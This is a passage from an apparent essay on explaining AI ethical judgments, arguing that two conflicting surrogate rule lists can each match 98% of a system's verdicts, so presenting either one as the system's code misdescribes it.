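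An ethical code therefore has to give the right verdicts and be something people can understand and apply, and these demands can conflict. Conflicting surrogates are evidence about whether short rules can meet both. If a thorough search finds many rule lists with 98% fidelity and none with 100%, no list of that length matches the network exactly, though a longer one might. Exact methods for small trees and rule lists can prove that no such list exists for a given set of test cases.

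The conflict undermines a common way of presenting surrogates. A company might publish the life rule as the code its system follows and correctly say that it matches 98% of the system's verdicts. But the harm rule also matches 98%, and under that rule Mara did nothing wrong. Neither rule mentions the phone call on which the system's verdict depended. The company could accurately describe the life rule as a summary that fits most of its system's verdicts but fails on half of the tested acts in which someone broke a promise in order to prevent a small harm.
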